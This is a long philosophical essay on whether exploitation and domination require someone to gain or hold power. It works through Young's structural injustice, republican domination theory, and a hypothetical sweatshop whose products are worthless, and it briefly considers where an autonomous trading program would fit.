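# Exploitation and Domination When No One Benefits

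## What exploitation, domination and structural injustice mean

Political philosophers use the ideas of exploitation, domination and structural injustice to explain what is wrong with unequal relations between people. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. Someone is dominated when they are subject to power they do not control, even if nobody ever uses it. Structural injustice is unjust constraint that many people produce together while acting within accepted rules, with no single wrongdoer. Calling something exploitation normally implies that someone has gained, and calling it domination normally implies that someone holds power. In most familiar cases the same person gains and holds the power, so there is little need to separate the two ideas. The distinction matters in more unusual cases, where nobody gains, nobody in particular holds the power, or both.

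### Exploitation

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* revived liberal interest in the subject, thought that all theories of exploitation share a common core: A exploits B when A takes unfair advantage of B, as the political theorist Maeve McKeown reports in *Global Structural Exploitation* (2016). Using another person's weakness is not always wrong, since a chess player may exploit a hole in her opponent's defence. In one of Wertheimer's cases of the wrongful kind, a shop owner doubles the price of snow shovels from $15 to $30 after a storm, and a customer who needs one pays. Both are better off for the sale, yet the customer feels that the owner has used the storm against her. Most philosophers add a benefit condition, so that A exploits B when A gains from a relationship with B by taking unfair advantage of B.

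"Unfair" is the hardest term to define. B can be exploited without ending up worse off than if the two had never met. A hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is alive because of the sale. She can complain that she did worse than she would have in a fair sale, but it is surprisingly hard to say what a fair sale is. One possible test is whether someone takes too large a share of the surplus a deal creates, but it works only in some cases. It fits an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), in which an employer gets $10 of value from an hour of someone's work and pays $3, when the worker could not live on less than $2. The employer keeps $7 of the $8 surplus. But if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus from her deal, and the test implies that she is exploiting the man who sold her the water.

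Wertheimer judged a deal's fairness by comparing the actual price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side is ignorant or under undue pressure. Robert Goodin thought the unfairness lay in pressing an advantage against a vulnerable person whom one has a duty to protect. For Hillel Steiner, exploitation requires an earlier injustice, without which the exploiter would have gained less from the deal and the exploited person more. On all three accounts the exploiter seeks an advantage, and philosophers have only minor disagreements about whether the exploiter must succeed in getting it.

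The gain also distinguishes exploitation from some related wrongs, such as abuse. A common allegation is that medical students suffer insults and belittling from their seniors, which can leave lasting scars. Their complaint is one of abuse, because nobody gains from this treatment in any normal sense. Medical interns who work long hours for low pay have a complaint of exploitation, because it is at least plausible that hospitals or patients gain from their cheap labour.

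Discrimination is similar. An employer who rejects an applicant solely because of his race wrongs him but takes nothing from him, so "exploitation" would be an odd word for it. But discrimination can become exploitative. The American legal and medical professions once kept many women out, and many of those women became schoolteachers. To the extent that society got better teachers as a result, it may have exploited these women without anyone intending to.

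Oppression, in the sense of depriving people of freedoms or opportunities to which they have a right, may or may not benefit anyone. A slaveholder both oppresses and exploits. Unemployed people may be oppressed without being exploited, unless someone gains from their having no work. Marxists reply that capitalists do gain, because a "reserve army" of people looking for jobs keeps wages down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that the capitalists are exploiting employed people, not the unemployed, and that unemployment makes this exploitation possible.

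The examples so far have mostly been of transactional exploitation, which occurs in single deals between two parties. Structural exploitation lies in the rules and positions of a social system. Under feudalism, for example, a serf owed his lord unpaid labour however pleasant the lord was. McKeown defines structural exploitation as happening when groups with a lower social standing have to give up their "productive powers" to the advantage of groups with a higher standing. Her main example is the migration of women from poor countries to rich ones to work as maids and carers. The International Labour Organization counted 52.6 million domestic workers worldwide in 2010, 19 million more than in the mid-1990s. McKeown argues that asking only whether each employer pays a fair wage would leave out why so many women migrate to do this work.

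The same case can look different depending on where one locates the unfairness. Matt Zwolinski's *Structural Exploitation* (2011) discusses the standard defence of sweatshops, that their workers earn more than most people around them, and considers whether the wrong might lie in the unjust institutions behind the deal rather than in the deal itself. Some economists in the Marxist tradition define exploitation without having to identify an exploiter. For them, a person is exploited if she does more labour than went into the goods she consumes.

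Even in structural exploitation, though, some people gain, whether they are lords, employers or richer households. A system can make some people vulnerable in ways that benefit others, but this is easy to confuse with the much less plausible claim that the system itself profits.

### Domination

The modern theory of domination comes from a revival of republican political thought led by the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. ("Republican" here refers to an old tradition of thinking about freedom, not to the American party.) They argued against the view, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Their standard counterexample is a slaveholder who is kind, or lazy, and leaves the people he owns alone. On the view that freedom is non-interference, these people are free, which cannot be right, because he could change his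 mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him. Republicans conclude that domination is a capacity, so the slaveholder dominates these people by being able to interfere with them, even if he never does.

Domination can take a milder form in an ordinary workplace. Suppose a manager can dismiss anyone at will but has never done so. Her staff may still laugh at her jokes and keep their complaints to themselves. Pettit's rule of thumb is that people are not dominated if they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. On the republican view, the manager's good character doesn't remove the domination, because her staff depend on her staying that way. An outside check, such as a law against unfair dismissal, would reduce it.

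The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports that republicans who follow Pettit think only agents can dominate, meaning beings with a general ability to act intentionally on their beliefs and desires. Weather and disease can ruin a person's plans, but they dominate people only in a metaphorical sense. The agent may be a group. However, some combination of other people could nearly always gang up on anyone, and if that were enough for domination, everyone would be dominated all the time. Pettit and Christian List reply that a group dominates only when it is organised enough to act as one. Students who all dislike their professor could in theory drive him out of the room, but they do not dominate him merely by being numerous. The case is different if they have agreed to drive him off campus after the next surprise quiz. Other philosophers think that markets or social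 norms can dominate without any such agent.

In Pettit's theory, a dominator need not gain anything from dominating. Pettit accepts that in a state of nature, with no law over them, loving parents would dominate their children as surely as cruel parents would, even if they gave up sleep and food for their children. Most dominators in history did benefit greatly. Thomas Wartenberg, whose theory of power McKeown draws on in her chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), holds that relations of domination persist because the dominator keeps receiving benefits from the people he dominates. His claim is about why domination lasts, and it is compatible with some domination benefiting nobody.

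A few philosophers link exploitation to domination. John Roemer's test for exploitation was, roughly, whether one group would do better, and the other worse, if the first left with an equal share of society's property. Jon Elster described a counterexample in which one group works hard for religious reasons, but only while it can look down on a lazy group nearby. The lazy group would be better off working more, but doesn't because it wrongly blames its neighbours' grim way of life on their long hours. The hard workers gain from the lazy group's presence and the lazy group loses from theirs, so the test counts the lazy group as exploited. Yet the two groups never trade, and hardly anyone would call this exploitation. To exclude such cases, Roemer's definition also requires the gaining group to stand in a relation of dominance to the other.

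Nicholas Vrousalis goes further and treats exploitation as a form of domination in which A uses power over B to enrich himself. If he is right, there can be no exploitation without a dominator. Richard Arneson objects that power and profit are not enough for exploitation. Someone selling sandwiches profits from other people's hunger, and there is nothing wrong with that unless the price is unfair.

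### Structural injustice

The philosopher Iris Marion Young drew attention to structural injustice in the early 2000s. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), she describes it as harm people suffer through processes in which many others take part. In her best-known example, a tenant faces homelessness even though every landlord and agent she met obeyed the law and treated her decently (summarised in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice*, Blog of the APA, 2025).

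### Two separate questions

Cases of apparent injustice fall into four kinds, depending on whether a particular agent holds the power and whether anyone gains.

| | **Someone gains** | **No one gains** |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent holds the power** | A slaveholder living off the labour of the people he owns | A spiteful tormentor |
| **No single agent holds the power** | A housing market that enriches some people | A competitive race that leaves everyone worse off |

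The slaveholder is the easy case, and every theory that has come up so far can find something to condemn in it.

The tormentor might be a prison guard who humiliates one prisoner day after day out of spite. He plainly dominates the prisoner, but it is doubtful that he exploits him, since all he gets is the satisfaction of humiliating him. If that satisfaction counted as a gain, nearly every deliberate cruelty would be exploitation, and the contrast between the insulted medical students and the overworked interns would disappear.

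Landlords gain from high rents, and Young said that some people face deprivation in such a housing market while others "derive significant benefits". An individual landlord also has power over his tenants, because he can evict them. But neither he nor anyone else sets the general level of rents or decides how many flats the city has.

The race is harder to picture, because in most real races someone profits by supplying the competitors. In a fishing village where the size of the catch depends only on how many fish there are, one crew might start sailing before dawn to reach the shoal first. The others follow, and before long every boat is going out in the dark and in bad weather. The village lands the same number of fish as before, but all the crews are more tired and in more danger. Nobody ordered this, and nobody is better off. Young uses Jean-Paul Sartre's term "counter-finalities" for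 results like this, which people's separate actions produce against their own intentions.

It matters which of the two is missing, because benefiting from an injustice and holding power over others require different abilities. A baby who inherits a block of flats benefits when rents rise, although she has never decided anything. Benefiting from an injustice also doesn't by itself make someone an exploiter. In Zwolinski's example, a builder profits from arson by rebuilding the burned house at the normal price, but exploits nobody. To benefit in the full sense, it seems enough to be what philosophers call a welfare subject, a being for which things can go better or worse. On Pettit's view, a dominator must be able to hold aims and act on them. Adult humans meet both conditions, so the difference is rarely noticeable in their case.

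An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps with little human direction. Many automated systems act with little supervision and still serve somebody. In some warehouses, for instance, algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall short, and the workers typically cannot appeal. The company that runs the warehouse has an interest in the result, so it is the obvious candidate for the beneficiary. An AI agent serving no human is one whose activity no human directs, endorses or profits from. An example would be a trading program that keeps running after its owner has died, while the money piles up in an account that nobody can open. All three conditions must hold, so a program that ignores its instructions but earns money for its maker still has a human beneficiary.

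The trading program's place in the table is unclear. It may be an agent, since it picks its trades in pursuit of a goal, but it may not have beliefs and desires in the sense that republicans require. Its balance goes up, but that may not make it better off, just as a thermostat is no better off for reaching its set temperature. If the program is an agent and things can go well or badly for it, it could belong in the same square as the slaveholder. If it is an agent with no welfare of its own, it belongs with the tormentor, though without the spite. If it is not an agent and cannot gain, any harm it does is closer to that of the fishing race.

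## A tenant with nowhere to live: injustice without a wrongdoer

Young's tenant is Sandy, a fictional single mother of two. Young told Sandy's story at length in the 2003 lecture and returned to it in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, five years after Young's death.

Sandy rents a flat in the centre of an American city and works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. She commutes on two buses and spends more than three hours a day travelling. When a developer buys her run-down building to convert it into flats for sale, she sees a chance to find somewhere better and nearer to her job.

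An agent at a flat-finding service listens to her, searches his listings carefully and goes out of his way to arrange viewings, but he finds little. Most homes near the mall are family houses, and the few flats are expensive. The suburban flats she could afford are mostly on the far side of the city from her work. In the city itself, few flats at her price are both decent and in a neighbourhood she thinks is safe for her children. The bus journey to work would be long from either place, so she spends her savings on the down payment for a car. She also applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years.

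After two months, with the eviction date close, she settles for a one-bedroom flat a forty-five-minute drive from work. The children will share the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed in the living room. Then the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as most landlords there do. She has spent her savings on the car, so she cannot pay the deposit and may soon be homeless.

No one in this story is easy to blame. The old landlord sold a building he owned, and neither law nor custom obliged him to find his tenants another home. (Young remarks that such an obligation would itself be a structural change, since it would give owners more say over who lives where.) The developer was meeting demand from well-paid professionals for homes in the centre. Sandy's employer gives her steady work, and the pettiness she puts up with there doesn't affect rents. The new landlord makes the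 same demands of her that he would make of anyone.

Sandy's first landlord may be an exception. Young says that landlords who fail to maintain their buildings deserve blame, and Sandy's old building was falling apart. The landlord probably did wrong her, but his neglect is not why she has nowhere to live.

Young still thinks that Sandy suffers an injustice. Sandy did nothing to bring it on herself, and it is not bad luck like being struck by lightning. A shortage of cheap, decent flats is predictable in a prosperous city that leaves housing to the market and has no large-scale non-profit building. People's decisions cause the shortage, although no one decided to create it. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, Robert Mugabe's government razed shanty towns, and the residents knew who was responsible for their eviction. A reader who thinks that any outcome is just if every step towards it was lawful and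 honest may not be persuaded. Young does not argue the point further in the lecture and assumes from then on that Sandy's position is unjust.

### Does anyone have to gain?

Young defined structural injustice more than once, and her wording changed. The definition in her 2003 lecture does not mention people who benefit. She mentions them only later in the lecture, when she says that such injustices "usually" produce both victims and some people with relative privileges.

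Two years later, Young's definition included the people who gain. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, says that structural injustice exists when institutions together threaten large categories of people with domination, or with losing the means to develop their abilities, while allowing others to dominate or giving them "access to an abundance of resources". *Responsibility for Justice* keeps the threat but describes the gain in weaker terms. It says the same processes "enable others to dominate or to have a wide range of opportunities" for developing their abilities, as quoted by Jonathan Wolff in his chapter of Browne and McKeown.

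Even this clause requires only that the same processes leave some people better placed than Sandy, not that anyone gain from her loss. A dentist who owns her house outright has plenty of opportunities, and the property market that shuts Sandy out may have helped the dentist get them. But the dentist would not necessarily be worse off if Sandy had a flat.

Wolff finds it unclear whether Young meant the passage as a strict definition or as a sufficient condition. He prefers the second reading, on which any case that fits the passage is a structural injustice, but other cases may be too. He grants that, at least in the standard case, domination may require a dominator, but he sees no reason why one person's deprivation must always enrich someone else. That requirement would make structural injustice zero-sum, when some social processes leave everybody worse off. He adds that anyone who did gain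 from Sandy's deprivation would seem to owe her compensation, and her case would then lose the feature that made it puzzling.

That last argument is a little hasty, because if the gains were spread thinly over thousands of home buyers, none of them would owe Sandy enough to house her, and it would still be unclear who should. But we can test Wolff's main point by changing the story so that nobody is better off.

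Suppose landlords in Sandy's city used to ask for a deposit of one month's rent. After some tenants default, one landlord starts asking for three. The people he turns away apply elsewhere, and the other landlords, afraid of being left with the riskiest tenants, raise their deposits too. Soon many flats stand empty because people like Sandy cannot afford to move in, and the owners lose more in rent than they save in bad debts. The mall cannot fill its job vacancies. Everyone would do better under the old deposit, but no landlord dares to go back to it alone. Sandy loses her home, as she did in the earlier version of the example.

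She seems to have the same complaint. Landlords and homeowners still have somewhere to live and many more options than she has, so the weaker reading of Young's clause still fits. Wolff also lists several reasons for calling a structural harm unjust, and none of them requires that anyone benefit. One is that the harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged, as it does here. Another is that it upsets plans people had good reason to make, for example when a family moves to a district for its buses and the service is cut at short notice.

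The result is different if everyone in the city, landlords included, runs the same risk of ending up on the street. Young's clause is then not met on either reading, because the processes leave no one with wide opportunities. Wolff would probably call this structural harm without injustice. One of his examples is pollution from household fires that burn fallen wood gathered in the forest, where no one sells the fuel and so no one profits. He thinks people have strong reasons to act together against such harms, whatever they are called. If this is right, Sandy's complaint depends on how unequally the risk is shared, and a risk can be shared unequally without anyone gaining from it.

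### The five faces of oppression

Young's account of exploitation is different, because it plainly needs a group that gains. *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young 2014), reprinted from a chapter of her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, divides oppression into exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism (treating one group's outlook as the norm for everybody) and violence. Young doubts that any single definition could cover the situations of all the groups that call themselves oppressed.

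Exploitation, in this scheme, is a steady transfer of "the results of the labor of one social group to benefit another". She starts from Marx's theory of wages and profits and extends it to other kinds of work. In much of the world, women grow or make goods that men take to market, and the men often keep all the income. The work of hotel porters and chambermaids raises the status of the guests they serve. Redistributing the money would not end the exploitation, she argues, because the same institutions would soon recreate the unequal distribution.

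Like McKeown's definition of structural exploitation, this one requires that someone gain. If the women's produce rotted on the way to market, the men might still be treating them unjustly, but nothing would have been transferred.

Marginalisation is the condition of people whom the system of labour "cannot or will not use", such as the long-term unemployed and many old or disabled people. Young thinks it may be the most dangerous of the five, because it shuts people out of useful participation in society and can leave them destitute. She thinks it can also harm people with enough money. A pensioner with a comfortable income may still be bored and feel useless. Nobody obviously profits from her boredom, and society may lose by it, since she could be doing something useful.

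Powerlessness is harder to classify. The powerless take orders and rarely give them, have little chance to use their own judgement at work, and do not command respect outside it. Young contrasts them with professionals, who have more authority and higher status but need not benefit from the others' powerlessness. A firm might become less efficient by refusing its clerks all discretion, and the clerks would be just as powerless as if the firm had gained.

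Young says that a group can be oppressed without another group oppressing it, yet she also says that for every oppressed group there is another that is "privileged in relation to" it. She makes this second claim right after saying that some groups benefit from the oppression of others and have an interest in its continuing, as if privilege and benefit were the same thing. Privileged people often do benefit, but the manager of an inefficient firm is privileged in relation to his clerks and might still do better if he trusted them.

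Sandy may suffer from more than one of these conditions. Her employer exploits her on Young's broadly Marxist view of wages, and she is probably powerless too, since she is a shop worker who takes orders all day. Losing her home is a further harm that is not obviously exploitation. A tenant who has been forced out pays no rent, and sleeping in a shelter does not make Sandy do more work for the mall.

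### Who should put it right

If no one is to blame for Sandy's position, it may seem that no one has to do anything about it. Young's answer is what she calls the social connection model of responsibility. She contrasts it with the liability model familiar from law, which looks for the agent who caused a harm and asks whether that agent acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. (Under strict liability, an owner may have to pay for damage that his property caused even if he could not have prevented it.)

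In Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. Finding one person guilty does not clear the rest. Normal practices, such as large deposits, are open to criticism, whereas the liability model uses them as the baseline for identifying a wrong. The responsibility is mainly forward-looking, because the process is ongoing and will keep harming people. People can discharge this responsibility only by acting together, since no single shopper or tenant could change the outcome.

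The model applies to Sandy as well. She looks for a flat in the suburbs partly because other people think the suburbs are better places to live. Young points out that such choices bring better schools and shops to the suburbs and drain resources from parts of the city. Sandy therefore plays a small part in the process that is about to make her homeless. Saying so does not blame her, because responsibility and blame are separate in this model.

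In Young's 2005 paper, people have this responsibility because they contribute to the process, whether or not they benefit from it. The landlords in the city of empty flats would therefore have it too, although their deposits cost them money. In another chapter of Browne and McKeown, the lawyer Virginia Mantouvalou writes that, for Young, people have the responsibility because they benefit from the injustice, which is not quite Young's view.

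One worry is that the model asks too much, because most people contribute to many unjust processes. In her 2003 lecture, Young suggests that people consider connection, power, privilege and interest when deciding where to put their efforts. *Responsibility for Justice* keeps the last three and replaces connection with collective ability, meaning that people who already belong to an organisation, such as a union or a church, can more easily act together.

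Power is the ability to influence the process, which a zoning official has and a lone tenant does not. People with little time should concentrate on the injustices they can do the most to change. The guide of interest concerns who has a stake in the outcome. The powerful often have an interest in keeping things as they are, while victims like Sandy have the strongest interest in change and often understand best how the process works. None of this depends on anyone having gained. Landlords losing money on empty flats, for example, would share Sandy's interest in lower deposits.

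Privilege is the guide that assumes some people gain. It picks out those who benefit, relatively speaking, from unjust structures. It differs from power, since a well-off home buyer is privileged in the housing market but can do little to change it. Young asks more of privileged people because they can adapt to new arrangements "without suffering serious deprivation", not because they have profited and owe something in return. A rich person who had gained nothing from the housing shortage could adapt just as well, so Young's reason also applies to people the guide does not pick out.

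### Powerful agents and the law

Many of Young's critics think she excuses too many people. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown, McKeown objects that landlords are not simply carried along by the market. A landlord can evict a tenant with whom he has had almost no dealings, because the law, the courts and the police back him. He gains nothing from homelessness itself, but he gains from the high rents that lead to it. He could charge less and evict fewer people. On this view, Young's talk of structures obscures powerful agents who could act differently and who often profit from not doing so.

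McKeown supports this with Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 10 per cent of tenants. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. These figures are good evidence that many evictions are avoidable, but they apply less directly to Sandy, who loses her flat because the building is sold and can't get another because she doesn't have enough money for a deposit. A lawyer might have won her some time but could not have increased the city's supply of flats. Desmond's larger proposal, housing vouchers for every low-income family, would have helped her more.

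McKeown concludes that there are three types of structural injustice.

| Type | The unjust outcome | Agents who could remedy it | Does the definition require a gainer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure** | Unintended and unforeseeable | None, short of changing the whole system | No |
| **Avoidable** | Foreseeable | Some, but they fail to act | No |
| **Deliberate** | Intended | Some, but they keep the injustice going | Yes |

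She classes the housing shortage as avoidable, since researchers have documented it thoroughly and proposed workable remedies. Her example of the deliberate type is the global garment industry, in which multinational companies lobby to keep labour cheap. She doubts that any pure cases exist. Climate change is a possible one, but even there states and companies could do far more than they do.

Only the deliberate type involves benefit, because in it powerful agents intend the injustice for what they gain from it. This leaves out a small set of cases. A government might keep a despised minority badly housed out of contempt, even if this left it somewhat worse off. The injustice would not fit the deliberate type, since the government would not profit from it, but "avoidable" would be too mild a word for an outcome it intended.

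The distinction also separates two complaints in McKeown's objection. The complaint about hidden profiteers doesn't apply to the city of empty flats, because nobody there is making a profit. The complaint about people who could act but don't still applies, since the council could cap deposits at one month's rent.

Mantouvalou makes a related point about the law through the true story of Marcell, a 26-year-old man with a nine-year-old son. In 2015 he worked in Newcastle as an agency cleaner for fifteen hours a week. He earned £6.70 an hour, then the legal minimum, or about £420 a month. He wanted to become a security officer but could not afford the £220 licence. He once lived on noodles for five months to save for a carpet, so that his flat would be ready when his son visited. When he got a job with longer hours, he had to pay more of his rent himself, and he said he had been better off working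 fifteen.

No employer or landlord in this story breaks the law, but Mantouvalou can point to particular rules behind the injustice. British courts have declined to treat businesses that use agency workers as those workers' employers, which leaves the workers with fewer rights. Welfare rules can require people to take this kind of work or lose their benefits. The official aims of these rules are respectable, and Mantouvalou doesn't accuse the state of setting out to harm anyone. Still, the rules make workers vulnerable, and employers take advantage of that. She calls this state-mediated structural injustice. The state makes the rules here, but private employers are the ones who gain from them.

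Mantouvalou asks the same questions about Sandy in her piece for the Blog of the APA. Which laws allowed the eviction of a mother of two, and why did the welfare system not protect her? Sandy is fictional, so nobody can look up the answers. Young accepted that zoning rules and policies on private investment had contributed to Sandy's plight, but she thought none of them was the major cause. Mantouvalou in effect replies that a fuller story might have shown otherwise.

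Jude Browne gives the most developed reply on Young's behalf in her chapter of Browne and McKeown. She takes untraceability to be the defining feature of structural injustice. If someone can trace a harm to a bad law or a greedy landlord, the liability model already covers it, and that part of the harm is not structural. Young still wanted to blame people who deserve it, but she claimed that some injustice remains after all the blame has been assigned, and that people in politics tend to ignore it. She was also cautious about blame for a practical reason. Accused people look for excuses or for someone else to accuse, and Sandy needs their cooperation.

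Andrea Sangiovanni, whose objection Browne discusses, denies that there is any such remainder. He holds that people who are causally linked to an injustice are liable for it, however slight or unwitting their part. He imagines a man wired to a torture machine with fifty million switches. Each switch turns on the lights in one person's house and adds an imperceptible amount to the man's pain, and everyone knows this. The example doesn't quite support his claim, because the people using the switches know whom they are hurting. A couple buying a renovated flat in Sandy's city may have no idea that she exists, and their purchase is not directly connected to her eviction.

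Browne's definition protects Young's idea but has a drawback. How much of Sandy's trouble counts as structural now depends on what an investigator would find in the city's records, and that might be rather little. Browne also allows that a structural injustice can become one for which somebody is at fault, as might happen in the city of empty flats. At first, nobody planned for deposits to be high, and nobody sees their effect on the city. Once the council has read a report on the problem and decided to do nothing, Sandy can blame the council, although still no one gains.

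## A garment factory that earns nothing: must an exploiter gain?

The city of empty flats suggests that people can suffer an injustice without anybody gaining from it. This is less obvious for exploitation, because nearly every definition of it includes a gain. A garment factory is a good test case because the women sewing there can do the same work for the same pay whether the owner makes a large profit, someone else gets the profit, or nobody profits because the shirts end up in a ditch.

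Suppose forty women in a poor city sew shirts for export, each working ten hours a day for $4. The only other work open to them is sorting rubbish at the city dump, which pays $2. After the owner pays for cloth, rent and electricity, a woman's daily work is worth $12 to him, so he keeps $8. Suppose also that a day's sewing would cost $7 in a market with many employers, where workers knew what their work was worth and could afford to wait for a better offer.

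### The owner makes a profit

On Wertheimer's account, the owner exploits the women by paying $4 for work that would fetch $7 on fair terms. They are still better off than they would be at the dump, but Wertheimer thinks both sides can gain from exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the owner's gain still comes at their expense. Each woman is $2 a day better off than she would be with no deal, but $3 a day worse off than she would be with a fair one, and the owner gets that $3.

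In the survey *Exploitation*, Vrousalis (2017) gives a starker example. Two people live off common land and earn 5 units each. One of them fences the land and hires the other, who does all the work and gets 6 units while the new owner gets 100. The worker has gained, but an equal split would have given them 53 each.

However, price may be the wrong test. McKeown reports an objection by the philosopher Ruth Sample, who imagines a market trader in a poor country charging a rich foreigner double for some fruit. The trader has charged more than the market price, so her conduct seems wrong on Wertheimer's account, even though the extra pennies mean nothing to the foreigner and a good deal to her.

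Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, can avoid this result because he defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment. In his view, A dominates B when A gets B to treat A's power over her as her reason for acting. A highwayman does this when his victim hands over her purse only because he has a gun. A doctor also has power over her patients, but she doesn't dominate them if they take their medicine because it will make them better. The factory owner dominates the women if they sew his shirts because he controls the only tolerable wage in the city, and he exploits them if they also do more for him than he does for them. The trader has no such power over the foreigner, who can walk to the next stall.

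These two accounts require a gain for different reasons. If exploiting someone means taking more than a fair share of what a deal produces, there has to be something to take. *Exploitation's grounding problem* lists Wertheimer, Roemer, Steiner, Sample and Arneson among those who think exploitation is wrong because of an unfair distribution. Vrousalis argues in his survey that without requiring a gain, we could not tell exploitation from attempted exploitation. Someone who offers to save a drowning child for a million dollars, then immediately withdraws the offer, has behaved exploitatively but may not have exploited the child. The required gain can be tiny or brief.

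Vrousalis also describes a man who owns two slaves. One produces more than she needs to live on, and he takes the rest. The other produces just enough to keep herself alive, so he gets nothing from her. Vrousalis finds it plausible that the man exploits only the first woman. The second still has a very serious complaint against him, but it is about domination.

### The clothes turn out to be worthless

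Now suppose the dye in the cloth gives people a rash, so nobody will buy the shirts. The owner has paid forty women $4 a day and earns nothing from their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar sweatshop, whose owner works his employees ruthlessly to make goods that unexpectedly have no market value. It leaves open whether he has exploited them.

The best reason to think he exploited the women is that they sat at the same machines for the same hours as they would have if he had made a profit, and he set their pay with the same calculation in mind. It would be strange if they needed a chemist's report on the dye to know whether he had exploited them.

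Vrousalis could reply that this was only attempted exploitation. But in his example of an attempt, the victim has not yet given anything up. If the rescuer withdraws his demand, the child's family keeps its million dollars. The women at the factory have already given the owner weeks of labour, and they cannot get it back. If we need a line between exploitation and an attempt at it, we could draw it at the point where the victim hands over her labour or money, whether or not the exploiter can use it.

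In an earlier paper, *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) says that an exploiter must extract a "net benefit", meaning a rise in the exploiter's overall well-being. The owner with the bad dye gets no such benefit. But Vrousalis also defines economic exploitation as using someone's economic vulnerability to appropriate the fruits of her labour, and the owner has appropriated the women's shirts, even if he cannot sell any of them. Vrousalis presents this second definition as a narrower version of his general one, so he probably assumes that the fruits are worth having.

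The answer also depends on what we compare the owner's position with. He has lost $4 a day on each woman, plus the cost of the cloth, compared with leaving the factory closed, but he has saved $3 a day on each compared with paying the fair wage of $7. If a smaller loss counts as a gain, he has gained from underpaying them. But this comparison makes the benefit condition almost empty, because anyone who underpays saves money by definition. Vrousalis instead compares the exploiter's position with what it would have been without the transaction, and on that measure the owner has lost.

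Whether the owner gained also depends on when we measure. Wertheimer distinguishes between benefit *ex ante* and *ex post*, roughly what a deal promises at the start and what it delivers. On the day he hired the women, the owner acquired a good chance of making $8 a day from each of them, and another businessman might have paid him for that chance. Or suppose the shirts were good and had a buyer, who went bankrupt a week before delivery. The owner would then have been better off for a while, and a short-lived gain is enough for Vrousalis. The owner never gained at all only if the shirts were unsaleable from the start and we ignore what he expected to earn.

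Cases where a loss follows a real gain are easier. Suppose the shirts sell well, but the sewing machines overload the wiring and start a fire that costs the owner more than he earned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an exchange like this is clearly still exploitative. If we took Vrousalis's phrase "net benefit" strictly, whether the owner exploited the women in March could depend on a fire in November. The encyclopedia's answer is more sensible, because a later loss does not undo a wrong already done.

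An exploiter need not know that he is exploiting anyone. Vrousalis describes a poor man who has to sell his only valuable possession, an expensive coat, to buy food. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little for it. The buyer wants a bargain but does not realise that the seller accepts the low price because he is hungry. Vrousalis thinks that the buyer still exploits him. If the buyer's ignorance does not matter, it may seem odd that the factory owner's hopes of profit should. This is a reason to prefer a definition that mentions only the actual gain, but not a very strong one, because the buyer was still trying to gain from the seller, as the owner was from the women.

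### The owner gets what he wants

An owner may also get what he wanted and be no better off. Suppose he cares only about breaking his late father's city record for the most shirts sewn in a month. He works the women hard, sells the shirts at cost and breaks the record, but he gains no money, no admirers and, to his surprise, no pleasure.

Whether he has benefited depends on which of two meanings of "benefit" is used. Ehring (2025) distinguishes them in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?* On the subjective reading, a person benefits from an interaction only if it helps to satisfy a goal or desire he has at the time. On the objective reading, he benefits only if it promotes his real interests. Some philosophers limit real interests to states of mind, such as pleasure, while others include things outside the mind, such as friendship. The new record-holder has benefited on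 the subjective reading, but not on most versions of the objective reading.

Ehring argues that wrongful exploitation does not require an objective benefit. The record-holder's case supports this view. He used forty women's poverty to get them to do something for him, and the foolishness of his goal doesn't seem to excuse him. An owner with an addiction may be an even clearer case. Suppose a distillery takes the shirts as staff uniforms and pays the owner in whisky, and he is slowly drinking himself to death with it. The whisky harms him, but it would be odd to conclude that he therefore doesn't exploit the women whose work earns it.

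A defender of the objective reading could point out that the owner might have sold the whisky and spent the money on something good for him. That is true, but it changes the test to whether an exploiter gains resources, which may or may not serve his interests.

Some definitions already make room for an exploiter who achieves a goal without benefiting in any other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Allen Buchanan, for whom exploitation is the harmful use of another person "for one's own advantage or for the sake of one's own ends". Breaking a record is one of the owner's ends. (Buchanan also requires harm, so he would have to show that the women are worse off in some way, despite earning twice what the dump pays.)

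Satisfying a desire is not always enough for exploitation. The spiteful prison guard got what he wanted, and so does an employer who turns away applicants because of their race, but neither is obviously an exploiter.

The record-holder differs from both men because he needed the women to do something for him. A plausible rule is that achieving a goal counts as a gain when the victim's work, body or property was the means of achieving it. The rule doesn't count the guard's success as a gain, because the prisoner's humiliation was the goal itself. Under this rule, an AI agent with goals but no welfare could also gain.

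### The money goes to someone else

Suppose next that the owner breaks even and lives on an inheritance. A foreign brand buys the shirts for what they cost him and sells them at a large profit, and its customers get cheap shirts. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes a 1974 definition by J. Tormey, in which exploitation involves gains "of some kind to someone". Taken literally, this does not require the exploiter to gain, so the brand's profit would be enough to meet the condition.

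Malmqvist and Szigeti (2019), in *Exploitation and Joint Action*, note that philosophers have mostly ignored gains that go to third parties. Wertheimer, an exception, discussed two kinds of case. In the first, one person acts on another's behalf. If the brand gives the orders and the owner merely carries them out, the brand exploits the women through him. In the second, the exploiter's own aims include somebody else's gain. A legal aid lawyer might talk a client out of a generous settlement because she wants to win a test case that would help a larger group. Winning is her aim, so it counts as a benefit to her. The same might be true of an owner who underpaid the women to raise money for a hospital in his village.

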